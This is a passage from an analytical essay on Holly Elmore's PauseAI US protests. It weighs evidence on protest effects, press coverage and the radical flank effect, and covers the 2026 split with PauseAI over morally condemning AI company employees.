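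The critics also disagreed about what to do next. PauseAI petitioned for safety to be the focus of future summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to steer the next one, in India, back to Bletchley's aims. He argued that combining extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would produce a weak compromise on all three. He preferred separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, partly because the Trump administration might tolerate something so narrow. His plan is probably more realistic, but it involves testing and securing models while companies go on building them. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, advised against reading too much into the change of mood, since the consensus on AI had been different in each of the previous few years.

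### What Elmore said about it

Very little of what Elmore said about Paris at the time is easy to find, though she may well have commented on X or in PauseAI US's newsletters. Jones quotes only Joseph Miller, who co-hosted the London protest, and the complaints about the French agenda came from PauseAI and its groups abroad.

Her closest documented remarks are about an earlier summit, Bletchley. In early 2024 she told The Inside View that the messages coming out of Britain before that summit had gone "back and forth". Some were about safety, which pleased the campaigners, but then someone would say that nobody wanted to stop industry, and the campaigners would start to worry. "The point was supposed to be safety", she said. By her account, the American protest of October 2023 was already partly an attempt to keep a summit from losing its focus. PauseAI's request in 2025 was therefore less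 of a departure than it looks when compared with the demands for Seoul, although Elmore was speaking a year before Paris and was not commenting on that summit.

In November 2024 someone asked PauseAI US whether Donald Trump's return would make lobbying for a pause harder, given the likely emphasis on defence and competition with China. Elmore probably wrote the reply, since she had promised to answer questions on the appeal. According to the reply, PauseAI US would keep protesting and lobbying whoever was in office, and a harder message was "a crucial reason to stay". The writer also criticised effective altruists for giving up too quickly on causes where they face an opponent.

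Vance's speech three months later was the kind of opposition the questioner had in mind. Persistence is a reasonable answer to one bad summit, since movements that succeed usually lose many times first. But it makes failure hard to recognise, because almost any setback can be treated as another reason to continue. The appeal sets only remote conditions for stopping. Elmore intended to keep PauseAI US going unless she could not afford to or became convinced that it could never do its work effectively.

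## Elmore's case for protest and the 2026 break with PauseAI

In the November 2024 fundraising appeal, Elmore explained why she organises protests. She argued that PauseAI US could do good without ever winning a treaty, and she expected most of its influence to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians are willing to discuss seriously. Neither the Seoul nor the Paris summit brought a treaty much closer, so the case for the summit protests depends largely on this argument.

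Elmore's case for protest begins with someone new to the subject, who hears that AI companies are doing something terribly dangerous and wonders "how come there aren't people in the streets?" Elmore called this a "bizarre missing mood". She argued that a protest makes the stakes visible and gives reporters a story. The coverage makes a pause more familiar to voters, who influence what elected officials think and do. Officials who still find a pause too drastic may then be more willing to accept something milder.

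### Small crowds and the press

People judge a threat partly by how others react, so someone who passes a dozen protesters outside OpenAI may conclude that hardly anyone is worried. Elmore replied that protest was a "highly neglected" part of AI safety and that nothing could replace the slow work of building a grassroots movement. On this view, a small protest is worth holding because it recruits people for a larger one.

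There is good evidence that protests can build a movement in this way. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the April 2009 rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, by comparing places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to local politics, so later differences between the places probably came from the rallies. Where it stayed dry, more people turned out, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010 and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people in one day. PauseAI's international protests of May 2024 and February 2025 probably drew a few hundred each, and nobody has shown that the effect holds at that scale.

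Elmore's case is stronger on press coverage. *TIME*, *Wired* and KQED covered the May 2024 protests, which is a lot of attention for crowds of 12 to 20. In February 2026, PauseAI's British group and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the harms AI is already causing, led about 300 people past technology companies' offices in London. This larger protest got more attention. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* covered it.

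The content of the coverage matters too. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) found that nonviolent protests by Black Americans in the 1960s moved the news and public opinion towards civil rights, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers. Violence by protesters turned the news towards crime and disorder. This supports Elmore's insistence on "unimpeachable" conduct. It also suggests a limit to what such conduct can achieve, because nobody has attacked her protesters, and well-behaved protesters are easy to ignore when nobody attacks them.

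In April 2026, Elmore was flying to Washington for a protest at the Capitol when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. "When I landed, suddenly I was getting these questions", Elmore told Goldman. The protest was part of PauseCon, a conference where PauseAI US trained volunteers in lobbying and sent them to meet congressional staff. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a participant's account, calls the conference "really, really good", but *Fortune*'s readers learned about Elmore's work mainly through an article about an attack she had nothing to do with.

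### The Overton window and the radical flank

Elmore says that polls encouraged her in the spring of 2023. If those polls were right, the public was already open to regulation before her first protest and did not need protesters to make it respectable. This is a difficulty for the next step in her case for protest.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, suggests a better account of what was missing. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), he writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians can safely disappoint voters who won't act on their opinions. Protest could help by showing that some voters will act, though only a large crowd would show that many will.

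Protests have also had less chance to change politicians' minds than anyone else's. When De Simone raised the possibility of losing control of AI with congressional offices in 2024, he was often the first person to mention it to them, even though the protests had been going on for more than a year. He found the offices more receptive than people might expect, and occasionally open even to a pause. This is encouraging for PauseAI US, but it is evidence for lobbying rather than protest.

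The last step in Elmore's case relies on the radical flank effect, the claim that a group with stronger demands makes moderate groups' demands easier to accept. PauseAI US told a potential donor that its lobbying could make the requests of more cautious AI safety groups "seem more reasonable and safe". Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments with about 2,800 participants in total, people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. The radical group increased support for the moderate one when it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had a radical agenda.

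PauseAI US has a radical agenda but moderate tactics, so this finding does little to support Elmore's case. Stop AI, whose founders wanted to break the law, is closer to the kind of group that produced the effect. The best evidence from outside the laboratory also concerns disruption. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. A demand for a pause may still make a testing law look modest to a legislator who hears both, but neither study shows this.

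### Polarisation, allies and extremists

Someone who read the 2024 appeal worried that public campaigning would turn AI into a partisan issue. PauseAI US described itself as "avowedly bipartisan", and De Simone made a point of meeting members of both parties. PauseAI US also argued that conflict between a rich industry and the public "is just what politics looks like". Two years later, the feared split had not appeared. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view in a poll published in October. The two parties might still disagree about what to do.

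Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, thinks the fear of involving the public is exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she complains that some of her colleagues treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" whose awakening could lead to anything.

Professionals in AI policy have a more practical complaint. One participant in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an online discussion, compared policy work to a team sport and called the campaigners "dead weight", because the professionals would have to spend their energy guarding against well-meant mistakes. Another participant replied that none of the professionals was even trying to score. Elmore again answered with the radical flank argument, that professionals can make modest requests inside government while her supporters ask for more outside. A clumsy protest could still hurt the professionals if officials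 can't tell the two groups apart.

After the attack on Altman's home, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but "is raising the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalise young and anxious followers. Elmore replied that PauseAI US vets its volunteers, that the public chat server was separate from its own channels, and that the suspect had never held an official role.

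Vetting covers members but not people who only hear the message, so it doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt's objection. But that objection applies to anyone who warns of extinction, including the heads of AI companies. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring people's concerns could itself feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

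### What changed in 2026

PauseAI put less emphasis on street protest for the next summit, in India. Before it opened on 16 February 2026, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. It also planned a demonstration that month, at the European Parliament in Brussels three days after the summit ended. Emails suit a thinly spread movement because they reach officials without a crowd, but part of Elmore's argument depends on strangers seeing people in the streets, which emails can't provide.

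The larger crowds gathered outside companies. On 21 March roughly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) mentions only "dozens" outside Anthropic, so the crowd may have grown along the way. Michaël Trazzi, the host of The Inside View, organised the march with the group Stop the AI Race. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. The marchers wanted each company's chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Trazzi thought the pause could be enforced once all of them had agreed.

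The march was more than ten times the size of the May 2024 protest outside OpenAI, but it was not Elmore's event, and Reichstadter, whom she had expelled, took part. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen protesters when they gathered under the same slogan on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in the city. In October activists rallied outside OpenAI again as part of a nationwide protest, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

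Turnout at Dreamforce was low even though AI risk had been in the news all month. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. On 10 September, Common Dreams reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate, had backed a pause (*Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Two days later Amodei published an essay suggesting that the industry slow down, and Altman and Musk supported it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

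The order of events points to causes other than the protests, although a Senate candidate endorsing a pause is the sort of change Elmore had hoped for, and Anthropic was the first stop on the march in March. Yildirim (2026), in *Politicians to Humanity*, notes that Amodei's September essay came only days after Coxon's warning set off a backlash against Anthropic. *The people fighting back against an AI future* (Huck, 2026) reports that a PauseAI volunteer in Britain helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned, so in that case the news led to the protest.

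Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Public pressure could have caused it, but so could worries inside the company, and a six-week delay at one developer is far from an international pause. The AP-NORC poll is also hard to interpret, because it followed three years of new products, job losses and accidents as well as protests, and many people were already worried in 2023.

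Better evidence would be an official or executive saying that a protest had changed a decision, or a comparison of opinion in similar places with and without protests, like the one Madestam and colleagues made. The protests may have been too small for that method to detect an effect. They could also have had effects that no poll would show, such as an engineer quietly turning down a job. Without such evidence, it would be wrong to credit the protests with an effect or to conclude that they had none.

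### The argument over moral condemnation

Around late summer 2026, PauseAI announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", but added that it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States. The exact date is uncertain, but people were debating the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, around the beginning of September. PauseAI had already been keeping some distance from the American group. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for support, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI US has "a different leadership team and approach".

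The dispute was about how to speak of people who work at AI companies. PauseAI said it endorsed "pointing out harmful actions" but condemned "attacks on people's character", which it considered a breach of its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore thinks moral condemnation is necessary. She wrote on X that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. She added that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because the people who reject it are the ones doing wrong.

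PauseAI's best argument is that a pause depends on people changing their minds. It believes that the AI safety community, including many people who work at or with the companies, is starting to do so, and that this will be easier for them if nobody has called them evil. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had argued in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that a peaceful and welcoming movement would help bring one about. Safety researchers inside the companies can also supply evidence that campaigners need, and they have less reason to help a movement that intends to punish them.

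In a blog post, Elmore imagined a near-disaster that persuades the world to pause AI development, and asked what should then happen to those responsible. She pointed out that defendants at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, had also argued that no law forbade what they did. Some people in the LessWrong debate thought that talk of such trials would make developers fight a pause harder, because they would have more to lose. Others replied that a trial is the lawful alternative to violence, so a commitment to nonviolence is no reason to oppose one.

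Elmore's best argument is her "missing mood" again, applied to individuals. If campaigners say a company may kill everyone and then treat its employees as respected colleagues, listeners will doubt that the campaigners mean it. Those employees can also easily ignore polite criticism. The stigma she had long wanted to attach to jobs at OpenAI inevitably falls on people as well as on their actions. Even some of her critics on LessWrong thought PauseAI had drawn its line in the wrong place, because people's actions are among the best evidence of their character.

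But a movement can have good reasons not to say everything it would be fair to think, and Elmore's position needs evidence that condemnation works. When someone in the debate asked for such evidence, noting that harsh condemnation did not seem to have achieved much for animals, a defender of Elmore cited personal experience and the radical flank effect. The experiments on that effect tested radical tactics, not insults. Coxon's resignation drew more attention than any of the summit protests, which suggests that insiders are worth winning over, but it is unknown whether stigma or respectful conversation is more likely to lead to another such resignation.

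PauseAI's earlier statement of its values could support both sides. PauseAI wanted to be friendly and "extra careful to not look crazy", but also promised not to sugarcoat its message. It is unclear how Elmore responded to the disendorsement itself.

The break makes another joint protest like those of May 2024 and February 2025 harder to organise. PauseAI now has to work with local groups or individual supporters in the United States directly, rather than through Elmore, and volunteers who belong to both organisations may have to choose one. The two organisations may also compete for the same donors. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore set a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups as badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety.

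A separation could help both organisations, but only if the public knew that there were two of them. A harsher PauseAI US might make PauseAI look moderate, and PauseAI would no longer have to answer for what Elmore posts. But the two still share a name, and even Goldman, who explains that PauseAI US is a separate organisation, later calls its director "Pause AI's Elmore".
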